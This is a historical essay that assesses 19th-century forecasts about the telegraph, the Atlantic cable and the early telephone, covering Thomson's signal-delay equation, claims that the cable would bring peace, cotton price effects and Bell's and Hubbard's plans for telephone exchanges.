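A law of 1866 let telegraph companies build along any post road in the country. In return, the government could buy all their lines after five years, at a price set by five appraisers. The Postmaster General would choose two, the companies would choose two, and those four would choose the fifth. The main companies accepted. Over the next few years members of Congress introduced several bills for a postal telegraph, but none passed. One would have created a government line from Washington to New York, charging 15 cents for ten words. Another, proposed by Gardiner Hubbard, later one of Bell's backers, would have chartered a private company to work with the Post Office.

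By 1873 the complaint had shifted from trading on secret news to high rates and poor access. Creswell objected that "arbitrary rates, unnecessarily high charges, and a want of facilities" at Western Union almost prohibited ordinary people from using the telegraph. Orton answered that rates had fallen by about half in six years. Both could be right, since rates could have halved and still been too high for most families.

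In 1881 the railway financier Jay Gould took control of Western Union. Gale, a publisher of historical archives, puts his share of the country's land telegraphs at 90 per cent. Bennett's son, who had inherited the *Herald*, had to send his news over Gould's wires. When Gould hinted at completing a telegraph line around the world, the *New York Times*, which opposed the monopoly, cited a scientific journal's warning that a continuous wire would shift the Earth's axis. According to the warning, Iceland would have to import ice from Italy, and New Yorkers would hunt elephants. Pessimists Archive, in *Telegraph Doomers of the 19th Century*, could not find the journal and suspects satire. The report was almost certainly satire aimed at Gould.

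The early critics correctly predicted that one private company would dominate American telegraphy. They were less accurate about the harm, expecting speculators to ruin people with secret news, when the most persistent grievance turned out to be the price of telegrams. Congress never used its right to buy the lines, although the government ran them for a year during and after the First World War.

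Britain nationalized its telegraphs, as Clay had wanted the United States to do. Parliament passed laws in 1868 and 1869 to buy out the private companies, and the Post Office took over in 1870. It charged a shilling for twenty words to anywhere in the country, and from 1885 sixpence for twelve. By 1902 the British were sending far more telegrams per person than Americans, which supports Creswell's view that high rates held down use. But the British service lost money in most years once the interest on its purchase price was included. Parliament had paid the companies generously, and newspapers got very low rates. Johnson's doubt about revenue was wrong for Western Union but fair for the British Post Office, which tried to serve everybody.

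### A telegraph in every house

At 6.40 on the morning of 13 April 1859, the telegraph office at Augsburg station, in Bavaria, received a message for Ernst von Lerchenfeld, the head of the regional government. The king's train would stop there at 7.35, and the king wished to see him. A messenger set out at 6.48 for Lerchenfeld's home, a mile away, arrived twenty minutes later, and then waited ten minutes for someone to sign the delivery slip. That left Lerchenfeld about a quarter of an hour to get to the station, but luckily the train was late. He afterwards wrote an angry letter complaining that telegrams often reached him an hour or more after they reached the office (Johnston, *The Telegraphic Revolution*).

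Andrew Wynter, an English physician and essayist, predicted in the *Quarterly Review* in 1854 that every house would have its telegraph. He was forecasting how the telegraph would be organised more than what it would do, because the instruments already worked and would fit on a table. The difficulty was paying for the wires and finding someone to operate the instruments.

Inventors largely removed the need for a skilled operator. A family could use a Morse key only if somebody learned the code and practised it, and few households could employ a trained clerk. In 1858 Charles Wheatstone patented a dial telegraph that anyone who could spell could use. The sender turned a crank to generate the current and pressed the button beside a letter. Pointers on the dials at both ends moved round together and stopped at that letter. The dial telegraph was slower than a Morse key worked by an expert. From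 the early 1860s the Universal Private Telegraph Company rented out these instruments and the wires to connect them.

Cost was harder to overcome. Orton's letter mentions a contractor who charged $850,000 for a city fire department's telegraph with 625 miles of wire, or $1,360 a mile. Orton chose the example to embarrass a hostile witness, and the price presumably included alarm boxes and other equipment. But even a tenth of the price per mile would have taken an American labourer about three months to earn. A private wire also allowed very little conversation, since it normally joined just two places.

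This limitation didn't matter to a merchant who sent messages all day between his office in town and his warehouse at the docks. Private wires therefore sold to businesses, newspapers and public offices, while most households still relied on messenger boys. Wynter had correctly predicted the kind of network, but it needed an exchange and an instrument that carried speech.

### Too much news, too fast

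People began complaining early about the telegraph's effect on the mind. Modern writers like to quote these complaints because they sound like complaints about the internet, but many of them are not predictions.

The best-known remark comes from Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* (1854), which observes that Americans are in a great hurry to build a telegraph from Maine to Texas, "but Maine and Texas, it may be, have nothing ...". This is a tentative judgement about what people had to say to each other in 1854. As a forecast of demand, it would have been badly wrong. Thoreau came closer to a prediction when he joked that the first news to reach American ears through a link under the Atlantic would perhaps be that "the Princess Adelaide has the whooping cough". When a cable opened in 1858, the early news included the end of a war between Britain and China.

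In August 1858, soon after that cable began working, two American newspapers disagreed about the telegraph's effect on the accuracy of news. The *New York Times* called telegraphic news "superficial, sudden, unsifted, too fast for the truth" and asked why anyone needed scraps of news from Europe in ten minutes when the mail took ten days. This was mostly criticism of existing news, though the paper also feared for the public mind. The *Public Ledger* of Philadelphia expected the telegraph to make journalists more careful, because daily contact with facts "will upset a great many fancies".

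There is evidence that the telegraph sped up both the correction of old errors and the spread of new ones. On 12 May 1846 the *Herald* printed President Polk's declaration of war on Mexico, received by telegraph, on its front page, and on the next page a letter from Washington speculating about what Polk might do. Faster news made such guesswork look foolish, as the *Public Ledger* expected. But President James Buchanan complained to Bennett in December 1860, in a letter that Adweek's *What's Short, Salacious, And Is Killing Journalism?* reprints in part, that "short and spicy" telegrams kept the country in constant excitement. City papers could contradict a false report the next day, but country readers might never see the correction.

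Merchants complained as well. In 1868 the New York businessman William E. Dodge spoke at a banquet in Morse's honour and doubted that the telegraph had been an unmixed blessing. He described a merchant who comes home tired to a late dinner and has to leave the table because someone in London has telegraphed him to buy flour in San Francisco. Dodge was describing the present from experience and made no forecast. The same year a journalist praised the telegraph for serving news "like a steak hot from the gridiron", so opinion was mixed. Karagöl (2013), in *Girdling the Globe, Networking the World*, a study of the British press between 1838 and 1871, also found more varied and thoughtful opinions than the famous phrases suggest.

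Some objections concerned relevance more than speed. The *Alpena Echo*, a small Michigan paper, cancelled its telegraph service because it kept receiving news of floods in Shanghai and massacres in Calcutta, "and not a single line about the Muskegon fire". The critic W. J. Stillman wrote in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1891 that American journalism had become an agency for collecting "the trivialities of the entire human existence". Both were judging the news of their day, and their complaints show how thoroughly Bennett's forecast had failed. He had expected the telegraph to leave newspapers with nothing but thought.

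In November 1889, the London weekly *The Spectator* argued that the telegraph forced everyone to think about everything at once, with poor information and no time to reflect. It predicted that constantly reading snippets would eventually damage people's intelligence. Doctors had been making similar claims for years. The American neurologist George Miller Beard named the telegraph as a major cause of neurasthenia, a supposed exhaustion of the nerves, and the British psychiatrist James Crichton Browne warned of the dangers of growing "velocity in thought and action".

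These forecasts of the telegraph's effects are very hard to score. Nobody in 1889 could measure the intelligence of newspaper readers, and *The Spectator* set no date by which the damage would show. Doctors in most countries later stopped diagnosing neurasthenia, so even a count of patients would reflect medical fashion more than the telegraph's effects.

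## The Atlantic cable: forecasts of signal speed and of peace, 1854 to 1872

Forecasts of a cable's speed could be checked with a watch, unlike forecasts of how telegraphic news would affect its readers' intelligence. In the 1850s people made both testable and untestable forecasts about a cable from Ireland to Newfoundland. Scientists and promoters argued about how many words a minute it would carry, while editors and politicians promised that it would bring nations together and leave them no reason to fight.

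Cyrus Field, a New Yorker who had made a fortune in paper by the age of 34, led the project. In 1854 urgent news from England took about ten days to reach New York by steamship. A telegraph engineer asked Field to back a line across Newfoundland that would save a day or two. Field looked at a globe and wondered why the line should stop at Newfoundland. Hunt (2020) remarks in *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* that Field knew too little about the technical obstacles to be put off by them.

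### Thomson's equation

The main obstacle was signal retardation, the delay and smearing of pulses in a long cable. According to the University of Glasgow's *William Thomson, Lord Kelvin 1824-1907* (2008), experiments by Latimer Clark and Michael Faraday led William Thomson, a Glasgow professor who later became Lord Kelvin, to calculate this retardation. *On the theory of the electric telegraph*, his letter of 28 October 1854 to the physicist George Gabriel Stokes, applied the theory to the size of cable that a long line would need. The Royal Society declined to print the paper in full and published an abstract.

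The calculation starts with a short stretch of cable. Current flows along it from higher voltage to lower, and the resistance of the copper limits the flow. If more current enters the stretch than leaves it, the difference stays there as charge, and the voltage rises. In the modern symbols of *The maths behind the trans-Atlantic telegraph cable* (2017), V is the voltage at a given point and time, I is the current, R is resistance and C is capacitance, the charge needed to raise the voltage by one unit. Taking R and C per mile, with x for distance along the cable and t for time, the two statements become:

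I = −(1/R) ∂V/∂x

∂I/∂x = −C ∂V/∂t

Substituting the first into the second gives the diffusion equation:

∂V/∂t = (1/RC) ∂²V/∂x²

The left side is the rate at which the voltage at a point changes. The right side is positive where the voltage is lower than the average on either side, so charge flows in and evens out the voltage. Heat spreads along a metal bar in the same way. The equation leaves out magnetic effects. *Kirchhoff's Theory* explains that these were too small to matter in a long submarine cable because charging the cable already slowed the signals so much.

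A signal that obeys this equation has no fixed speed. It spreads out as it travels, so at the far end it rises slowly and takes a long time to fade. The time this takes is proportional to R × C × L², where L is the length of the cable. Length is squared because a cable twice as long has twice the total resistance and also needs twice the charge, so filling it takes four times as long.

A thicker cable reduces signal delay because resistance per mile falls with the square of the conductor's diameter, while capacitance per mile depends only on the proportions of copper and insulation. If an engineer makes the copper and insulation six times as thick, resistance per mile falls to a thirty-sixth and capacitance per mile stays the same, which exactly offsets a sixfold increase in length.

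Thomson used these numbers at the British Association's Glasgow meeting in September 1855. A cable of about 300 miles under the Black Sea, from Varna to Balaklava, carried at most five words a minute. A similar Atlantic cable would be six times as long and thirty-six times slower, carrying one word every seven minutes. Matching even the Black Sea cable's speed would take thirty-six times as much copper and insulation per mile, so the project looked commercially hopeless either way.

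### A surgeon's denial

At the same meeting Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electricity a few years before, was much more optimistic. He concluded from experiments paid for by John Watkins Brett, a cable promoter, that ordinary cables could reach India, Australia and America. Whitehouse had joined the separate wires inside two new cables to make 1,125 miles of conductor, then sent pulses into one end and recorded what came out of the other on moving paper tape.

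In August 1856 he answered Thomson directly and called the law of squares "a fiction of the schools". The columns below give, in order, the distances, his measured delays, and the delays calculated from the shortest wire by simple proportion and by the law of squares.

| Miles of wire | Measured delay (seconds) | In proportion to length | By the law of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
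| 498 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 2.9 |
| 1,020 | 1.42 | 0.98 | 12.1 |

The measurements are much closer to simple proportion than to the law of squares. Whitehouse also found that doubling the wire from 500 to about 1,000 miles reduced the number of distinct pulses it could carry in the same time only from 350 to 270, whereas the law of squares would have reduced it to below 90.

Thomson first replied, unconvincingly, that the results must agree with his theory, though he could not yet say how. After studying the details, he gave a good answer. The current at the far end rises gradually, so it has no single moment of arrival. A sensitive relay or a powerful battery registers it early, and the receiver's coils add their own delay. The square law holds only when the experimenter sends the same kind of signal and waits for the same fraction of the full current on every length of cable, whereas Whitehouse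 had timed the first detectable trace.

Whitehouse's other main finding was that a bigger conductor gave no improvement. He had tested this by sending current through three separately insulated wires at once. Three such wires have a third of the resistance of one wire but three times the capacitance, so R × C is unchanged, and Thomson's equation also predicts no improvement. A single thick wire does reduce R × C, because its resistance falls by more than its capacitance rises. Faraday got this wrong in January 1857, when he told a meeting of engineers that a larger wire meant more delay, and Cyrus Field readily quoted him.

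In November 1856 Thomson admitted that he had made a mistake too. He had blamed retardation for the slowness of the Black Sea cable, but the cause was badly chosen and badly adjusted instruments. Worked properly, the cable should have carried about 100 words a minute. The law of squares was unaffected, but he had applied it to the wrong starting figure. His new estimate for the Atlantic was a letter every 3.5 seconds, or 200 twenty-word messages a day, which is nearly three words a minute. At 30 shillings a message, this would earn about 10 per cent a year on £1 million.

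A prospectus for the Atlantic Telegraph Company appeared in the same month and promised investors more than 40 per cent on £350,000. By then hardly any forecasters were neutral. Whitehouse became the company's electrician at £1,000 a year, with a share in future profits, and Thomson joined its board in December. Thomson had expressed his doubts before he joined, so they are better evidence than his later optimism. In his 1856 paper *On practical methods for rapid signalling by the electric telegraph*, he forecast that a new system would make an ordinary Atlantic cable nearly as fast as a short line. Each swing of a needle would stand for a whole letter. He gave the system up because stray currents in the earth made the swings too unreliable.

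| Date | Forecast or measurement | Words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Thomson, scaling up the Black Sea cable | 0.14 |
| October 1856 | Morse's forecast | At least 10 |
| November 1856 | Thomson's revised forecast | Nearly 3 |
| November 1856 | Whitehouse's forecast to Glasgow investors | About 7 |
| August 1857 | Test through 2,500 miles of finished cable | 1.25 |
| January 1858 | Whitehouse's report of tests in storage | 4, using abbreviations |
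| The same tests | Estimate by J. N. Hearder, who watched many of them | About 1 |

### The cable of 1858

The prospectus also promised a working cable by the following summer. Whitehouse asked for three months to test designs, and by his account Cyrus Field answered "Pooh, nonsense". A committee with no cable engineer on it chose a conductor with 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile, though Charles Bright, the chief engineer, later said he had wanted 392 pounds.

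The cable snapped twice in August 1857 and three times in June 1858. Between those attempts it lay in open sheds, and hot sun had melted some of the insulation before it was stored there. Two ships finished laying the cable on 5 August 1858, to general surprise.

Whitehouse's relays hardly worked. The longest complete word that one of them recorded in Ireland was "be". The operators instead used Thomson's mirror galvanometer, left over from the failed signalling system. A faint current turns a tiny mirror in the instrument, which moves a spot of reflected light across a screen. One clerk called out the movements and another keyed them onto a paper tape. Whitehouse posted some of these tapes to the directors as signals received by "the Company's instruments", and the directors assumed that his relays had made them.

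Whitehouse also drove the cable with five-foot induction coils that produced thousands of volts, which probably worsened existing weak spots in the insulation. A fault does most harm to signals that start near it. In Hunt's example, a fault ten miles from the Irish end conducts current as easily as ten miles of cable. Half the current arriving from Newfoundland still reaches Ireland, but only about one part in 200 of a current from Ireland reaches Newfoundland. Whitehouse guessed that the fault was in the harbour and had the cable pulled up there against orders, but the main fault lay hundreds of miles out, in deep water. The directors dismissed him on 17 August, and the cable had stopped working by early September.

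Hunt shows that sending Queen Victoria's greeting of 98 or 99 words took far less time than the sixteen hours or more that many accounts report. The longer time includes interruptions while Whitehouse's men worked on the cable in the harbour. *The maths behind the trans-Atlantic telegraph cable* gives the cable's speed as about 0.1 words a minute, which matches the longer time and is therefore misleading.

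The cable failed because its insulation broke down, which can happen whether or not the law of squares is true. The failure is therefore poor evidence for Thomson's theory, though it is sometimes described as confirming it. The test aboard ship in 1857 is better evidence, because the cable carried one and a quarter words a minute when Morse had promised ten.

### The inquiry and the cable of 1866

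Cables to India through the Red Sea and from France to Algeria had also failed by 1860. The British government and the company set up a joint committee, which questioned Whitehouse, Thomson and many engineers from December 1859. In its 1861 report, the committee blamed the failures on poor design, manufacture and handling, and concluded that long cables could succeed if their makers took proper care.

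In 1857 Thomson found that copper wire from one supplier conducted nearly twice as well as wire from another, though both looked pure. He persuaded the cable company to specify conductivity when it ordered extra cable, which no contract had done before. In 1862 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, in *Experimental Researches on the Transmission of Electric Signals Through Submarine Cables*, used Thomson's theory as the starting point for new trials on various lengths of a single cable.

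The *Great Eastern*, the largest ship afloat, lost a cable in mid-ocean in 1865 and laid one successfully in July 1866. The new cable had about 300 pounds of copper per nautical mile and at first carried about eight words a minute. That is between two and three times Thomson's revised forecast, for a cable with nearly three times the copper of the 1858 one. The agreement is partly luck, since the insulation and instruments had changed as well, but his equation does allow roughly that gain. Whitehouse's figure of seven words a minute looks good beside eight until one remembers that he had promised it for the thin cable. (The common claim that the 1866 cable was eighty times faster than its predecessor divides eight by the misleading 0.1.)

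A message of up to twenty words cost £20 at first, about thirteen times what Thomson had assumed in 1856, although the company halved the charge within months. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, who designed the *Great Eastern*, had reportedly said at the start that doing the job properly would cost about £2 million. The company set out with £350,000, but the eventual total was very close to Brunel's figure.

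### "Old prejudices and hostilities"

People predicted that the telegraph would bring peace before the Atlantic project began. When engineers first laid a wire under the English Channel in 1850, *The Times* predicted that it would unite Britain and France so closely that they would cooperate to keep the peace of the world. Morse told a London dinner in 1856 that the telegraph would be the bond of "a firmer peace and a better understanding". At the start of the 1857 expedition, the Earl of Carlisle asked what excuse there could be for war when a full explanation could cross the Atlantic faster than a sunbeam. *Futurism, Universalism, and the Moral Agency of the Electric Telegraph* (Bektaş, 2011) collects these and many similar statements.

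The 1858 cable prompted the boldest forecasts of peace. Its first official message, as quoted in *The Father of the Atlantic Cable*, included the words "on earth peace and good will". A writer in *The Times* wrote that "the hearts of the civilized world will beat in a single pulse". In a history of the telegraph published that year, the American journalists Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick concluded, as quoted by Elon University, "It is impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist". George Wilson, professor of technology at Edinburgh, told students in a lecture for the 1858–59 session that the telegraph's mission was "emphatically one of peace", because it gave mankind a common speech. Anderson (2023), in *Rare Opportunity or History Revisited?*, takes this to mean that people hoped to resolve disputes before they grew into wars.

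Some of these statements are better predictions than others. Nobody can check whether hearts beat in a single pulse. Wilson described the telegraph's purpose, which it could fail to achieve. Briggs and Maverick predicted an effect, and their forecast was very strong because they called continued hostility impossible.

The rhetoric contained an argument worth taking seriously. The argument was roughly that nations often fight because one misjudges the other's intentions, or because an insult goes unexplained for weeks while anger grows. A fast message would let a government explain itself before fighting began, leaving the other side no reason to fight. Regular contact would also make the two peoples fonder of each other.

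Some earlier events supported the prediction that a cable would promote peace. In June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend its restrictions on American trade, a leading grievance of the United States. Congress, unaware of the announcement, declared war two days later. A cable would very likely have prevented the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, which was fought two weeks after negotiators in Belgium had signed a peace treaty. About two thousand British soldiers were killed, wounded or captured there.

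An Atlantic cable might not have prevented the War of 1812. When the news about trade reached Washington that summer, President James Madison fought on because the British navy was still seizing sailors from American ships. The two governments understood each other well enough on that point but disagreed about it. The New Atlantis identifies the weak step in the argument that the cable would bring peace as the assumption that no group has interests fundamentally different from another's and that familiarity breeds affection. The argument also assumes that governments send honest messages and believe the ones they get, but a government can bluff by cable.

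### Wars between well-connected enemies

The United States had one of the world's densest telegraph networks when its Civil War began in 1861. North and South shared a language, and their newspapers had exchanged news by wire for fifteen years. That November, *Harper's Weekly* celebrated the new line to California with a picture that included the words "perpetual union". Jeremy Stolow points out in *Telegraph* that almost everything else in the magazine was about the war.

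The forecasts of peace also failed in Europe. Austria and Prussia fought in 1866, and word of peace between them was among the first news to cross the new Atlantic cable. In July 1870 the Prussian king sent his chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, a telegram about a conversation with the French ambassador at the resort of Ems. Bismarck wanted to create a misunderstanding, so he shortened the telegram to read like an exchange of insults and gave it to the press. The telegraph spread his version across Europe overnight, and France declared war within a week.

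The Indian rebellion of 1857 is a harder case for both sides, because rumour did play a part. Indian soldiers in the East India Company's army believed that new rifle cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which offended Hindus and Muslims. The authorities tried to reassure them, but many were not convinced. The soldiers and their officers were often in the same camp, so slow messages did not cause their disagreement. India already had its own telegraph, and clerks at Delhi used it to warn British garrisons to the north, which then disarmed Indian regiments before they could join the revolt.

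The most valuable messages on the 1858 cable also concerned the rebellion. The army had ordered two regiments in Canada to sail for India. On 31 August, with the revolt fading, officials in London cancelled the orders by cable and saved about £50,000. James Burn Russell, who worked at the Irish station, wrote in his journal that such wires would become the nerves of an empire with London as its brain. His forecast was much more accurate than Wilson's. The revolt had hurried the British government into seeking a line to India, which opened through Ottoman territory in 1865. In August 1872 the overland line across Australia connected that continent to the network.

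Rulers elsewhere saw the same use for the telegraph. An American missionary in Beirut reported in 1874 that it let Constantinople move the whole Ottoman Empire "like a machine". Rebels used it too. Talat Pasha, a leader of the Young Turks who ended Sultan Abdülhamid II's reign in 1909, had started out as a telegraph clerk.

Thomson was less careful about politics than about copper. In 1887 he told a telegraph jubilee that Dublin could now send its complaints to London at 462 words a minute. He said this proved the "utter scientific absurdity" of wanting a separate Irish parliament. Irish nationalists had never complained that communication with London was too slow, and most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922.

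In July 1914 every government in Europe could reach every other within hours. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept an ultimatum, which left the other powers the same time to find a settlement. If messages had still gone by courier, nobody could have expected those powers even to reply in that time. Austria-Hungary then declared war by telegram. The German emperor and the Russian tsar, who were cousins, exchanged friendly telegrams in English, signed "Willy" and "Nicky", and on 29 July the tsar suggested taking the dispute to the international court at The Hague. Germany declared war on Russia three days later. Few exchanges have come closer to Carlisle's "full explanation", yet this one did not prevent war. The cables do not explain why the powers went to war, but the speed of messages probably made the crisis worse by leaving ministers and generals little time to think.

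### What a defender could say

The claim that cables made some wars less likely is easier to defend than the claim that they made war impossible. It is still difficult to test, because historians cannot count the wars that cables prevented.

The best example is the quarrel over the *Alabama*, a British-built Confederate warship that had sunk dozens of Northern merchant ships. Some American politicians wanted Canada as compensation. In 1871 British negotiators consulted their government by cable during talks in Washington, and the two countries agreed to arbitration. When the agreement nearly collapsed the next year over the size of the American claims, the governments again used the cable to rescue it, and Britain paid $15.5 million.

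Even here the cable helped two governments that already wanted to settle. They had also settled a dangerous quarrel without a cable, after an American captain seized two Confederate envoys from a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, in 1861. Messages then took about two weeks each way, so both governments had time to cool down, and Washington let the envoys go. Britain and the United States have been at peace since 1815, about fifty years before the cable.

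The other good evidence for the forecast of peace is the International Telegraph Union, which twenty states founded in Paris in 1865 to agree on common rules and charges for messages that crossed their borders. Harvard and Schipper (2011), in *Asymmetries of Transnational Telegraphy, 1855–1939*, note that historians often call it the first modern intergovernmental organisation and that many later bodies copied it. The telegraph did make governments cooperate, at least on telegraphy, but Austria and Prussia, both founding members, were at war with each other the next year. In 1908 the union decided to put up a monument in Berne for its fiftieth anniversary in 1915, but the First World War delayed the unveiling until December 1922.

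Historians interpret the promises differently. Some treat them as salesmanship, which was common. The company behind the 1865 expedition, for example, hired William Howard Russell of *The Times* as its official narrator. Bektaş accepts this but does not think it explains everything. Edward Copleston, a bishop with nothing to sell, could hardly sleep after seeing a telegraph demonstration in 1840 and expected it to work "incalculable change in human affairs". Bektaş concludes that the telegraph served whatever purposes its users already had.

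Harvard and Schipper go further, arguing that historians have repeated Victorian phrases about the end of distance as if they were findings. In their view, the network was uneven by nature and brought the world's centres of business and politics closer together without uniting mankind. They also report the historian Menahem Blondheim's argument that the Atlantic cable had a "dynamic of distancing". In his account, short, expensive messages left no room for reasons and qualifications, so they made people more aware of their differences. They worked best for impersonal facts such as stock prices. This explanation suits diplomacy better than newspapers, which could still send long reports by mail.

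Karagöl found that some Victorians did not believe the slogans, and Thoreau had already expressed doubts in *Walden* before anyone laid an Atlantic cable.

### The price of cotton

When Cyrus Field showed a sample of the cable to Liverpool merchants in November 1856, one broker exclaimed, "There's the thing to tell the price of cotton!" This was probably the most accurate social forecast anyone made about the project, and an economist has since measured its accuracy.

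Merchants in New York bought cotton and shipped it to Liverpool to supply the spinning mills of Lancashire. Before the cable, they based the size of each shipment on Liverpool prices that were about ten days old, and the cargo then spent more time at sea. If demand in Lancashire changed in the meantime, they had sent too much cotton or too little.

For *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018), Claudia Steinwender collected daily cotton prices in both ports, daily shipments and the arrival dates of news from newspapers of the time, and compared the months before and after July 1866. The date makes a good natural experiment because engineers had failed so often that no merchant could have planned around their success. The cable also couldn't carry cotton, so it could affect the trade only through information.

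The gap between the New York and Liverpool prices fell by about a third on average and became much steadier. Average exports rose, and they varied more from day to day because merchants were now responding to what the mills wanted. Steinwender put the gain at about 8 per cent of the annual value of the cotton exports. A simple comparison of the two periods could mislead, because the American Civil War had ended only the year before and the cotton trade was still recovering. But there is also evidence from before the cable, when steamers brought news at irregular intervals and New York merchants changed their shipments when it arrived.

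Other trades gained in similar ways. *The Development of Telegraphy, 1870–1900* (Wenzlhuemer, 2007) describes how European merchant houses wired agents in South America about which coffee was in demand and chose ports by the latest news of harvests and prices. A merchant with a shipload of cotton could easily recover the £20 cost of a message, but families still wrote letters to relatives in Boston.

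## The telephone from 1876: believers, doubters and invented quotations

Families and small firms could use the telephone themselves, unlike the Atlantic cable. But a customer who leased a pair of telephones in 1877 got little more than one of Wheatstone's private telegraph wires, adapted to carry speech. Believers thought this would grow into a system connecting everybody. Doubters mostly thought the telephone was a clever instrument with a small market, and several had better reasons than the ones later writers invented for them.

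Most people's first sight of a telephone did not suggest a network. On 12 February 1877, 600 people in Salem, Massachusetts, listened to a speech shouted into a telephone in Boston, sixteen miles away. Everyone could hear the voice, but only listeners within about six feet could make out the words. Bell told this story to London engineers that October in *The Telephone*, and added that he had always had one end in view, "the practical improvement of electric telegraphy".

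### Bell's central office

Earlier in 1877, Bell had described a central office that could connect many telephones in a lecture in New Haven. George Coy, a Civil War veteran who managed a telegraph office, was in the audience. According to Today in Connecticut History's *The World's First Commercial Telephone Exchange & Connecticut's First Transcontinental Phone Call* (2020), Coy persuaded two local investors that he could build one, and the exchange opened in January 1878. *The Telephone in Iowa* reports that it had eight lines and twenty-one telephones, so most subscribers must have shared a line.

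On 25 March 1878 Bell wrote to British investors who were forming a telephone company. He asked them to imagine cables of telephone wires running under the streets or overhead, with branch wires to houses, shops and factories. All the wires would meet at a central office, where someone could connect any two places in the city. Other wires would link the central offices of different cities, so that people in distant parts of the country could talk to each other. Bell called the city plan "impracticable at the present moment" but firmly believed it would come. He admitted that it might seem "Utopian and out of place" at a meeting about present business, but he urged the investors to keep it in mind so that whatever they built first could later become part of the larger system.

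Bell predicted both what the equipment would do and how a company would organise it. His layout, a main cable with branches to each building, resembles a city's gas or water supply. He gave no dates, which makes his predictions harder to fault, and he was writing to people whose money he wanted. He still admitted that the plan wouldn't yet work, which counts in his favour because he had good reason to leave that out.

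The letter became famous partly because it suited the company that grew out of Bell's patents. In November 1922 H. B. Thayer, the president of American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), read a long extract to a convention of state utility regulators in Detroit. The speech appeared in the International Western Electric Company's *Electrical Communication*. Thayer wanted the regulators to accept a single national system under AT&T's leadership, and the letter let him present that system as the founder's plan. He also told them that Bell had written it before any exchange existed, although Coy's had already been open for two months. *Telephomania* (2014), a history of the early telephone business, warns that admiring accounts of AT&T often "verged on the hagiographic".

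The letter is still genuine, but Bell was extending something he could already have visited. In March 1878 an exchange could serve twenty-one telephones, though one for a whole city was still impracticable.

### 499,500 wires or 1,000

Without an exchange, every pair of subscribers who want to talk needs a separate line. Each of *n* subscribers needs *n* − 1 lines to reach all the others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every line twice, once from each end, so the total is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Connecting 1,000 subscribers this way takes 499,500 lines, compared with 1,000 through an exchange.

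An exchange saves more lines with each new subscriber. Connecting the 1,001st subscriber to all the others would take 1,000 new lines without an exchange but only one with it. The existing thousand also gain another person to call without paying for more wire. A private line doesn't become more useful as more people subscribe, which is why forecasts based on private lines were so low.

The exchange, however, still had to make all those connections possible inside its own building. Suppose one operator can answer 100 subscribers and needs a socket for every line in the exchange. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers then has ten operators and 10,000 sockets. With 10,000 subscribers it has 100 operators and a million sockets, so ten times the subscribers require a hundred times the sockets. Neighbouring operators could share a panel, which made the real numbers smaller, but sockets still multiplied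 faster than subscribers. Thayer told the regulators in 1922 that the difficulties of telephone service grew "in more than direct ratio with the development".

Early promoters did not foresee this. Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's backer and father-in-law, wrote in 1879 that the expense per customer fell rapidly as an exchange grew. The operating cost of the average American telephone did fall by about 4 per cent a year between 1880 and 1916, as Purple Motes calculated, but better equipment may explain more of that fall than larger exchanges do.

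### Hubbard defends himself

Hubbard's most far-sighted statement comes at the end of an embarrassed explanation of the Bell Telephone Company's spending. Early in 1879, in his *Report from Gardiner Greene Hubbard to the Stockholders and Directors*, he had to account for the company's first six months in its new form. It had spent all $75,000 of its working capital and owed about $40,000 more. The directors had taken away the powers of the executive committee that ran the business, and Hubbard conceded that he might have done the same in their place.

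Most of the trouble came from Chicago. The committee had a rule against investing in local exchanges, but broke it there because Western Union's allies were signing up customers. An exchange in St. Louis had cost less than $4,000, so the committee expected to pay no more than $5,000 in Chicago. A careful estimate in September 1878 put the cost at $12,000 to $15,000. The figure rose to about $20,000 by October and about $30,000 by the end of November, and the actual cost passed $40,000. Hubbard had felt "entire confidence" in the September estimate because it came from the only people with any experience of such work.

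The same report contains a very good long-range forecast. The company had about 12,000 telephones on lease, and Hubbard expected "over 100,000" soon and an exchange in every considerable city and town. The last of the policies he had recommended was to be ready to take over much of Western Union's telegraph business and let anyone "converse with any other person in any part of the country".

ROTEL's *From Dots and Dashes to Dial Tones* puts the number of American telephones at 250,000 by 1886, so the total reached 100,000 within a few years. Exchanges did spread to towns everywhere, but national conversation took much longer, and callers in New York could not reach San Francisco until 1915. By 1922, Thayer could claim one telephone for every eight Americans and a connection within reach of practically every home and business. Hubbard's forecast for the country decades ahead depended on people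 wanting the service, and it was right. His forecast for one exchange a few months ahead, which depended on the price of poles, wire and labour in Chicago, was wrong by a factor of eight.

Hubbard had some evidence of demand. The local manager in Philadelphia at first charged $3 a month and struggled to find customers. By January 1879 he had connected more than 200 to his central office and raised the price to $5, yet new customers were easier to find. Weaker competition from Western Union may have helped, but an exchange with 200 people on it is also worth more to the next customer than an empty one. Hubbard saw the commercial consequence, writing that the first company to occupy a city could hold it against any newcomer. He was also considering cheaper service in small towns, at $2 a month, including for "social purposes".

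Hubbard also wanted the company to acquire a substantial interest in all the local exchange companies, so that it could stay in business after its patents expired. AT&T later did this thoroughly. By Thayer's account, in 1922 it owned all the voting stock of fourteen regional companies and 78 per cent of the stock of nine others. Hubbard's recommendation deserves slightly less credit as a forecast than it seems to, because he was making it to people who could carry it out.

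He had not foreseen the exchange when he began selling telephones. He wrote that the "district system" was unknown in 1877. The name came from the district telegraph companies, whose subscribers used a wire to a central office to call for a messenger. Many of Bell's agents had worked for one of these companies, so they were used to wires running from many buildings to one room. The telephone gave customers a reason to have those wires connected.

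### Forecasts for busy men

Newspapers and magazines soon took an interest in the system as well as the instrument. The New York Times published *The Phones Of The Future* on 9 June 1878, and Scientific American published an admiring article, *The Telephonic Central Office System*, on 10 January 1880. The Spectator's *The Telephone Exchange*, published on 20 September 1879, was one of the liveliest British forecasts. Its anonymous writer, who cheerfully admitted understanding nothing about machines, had watched a demonstration of Edison's telephone in London.

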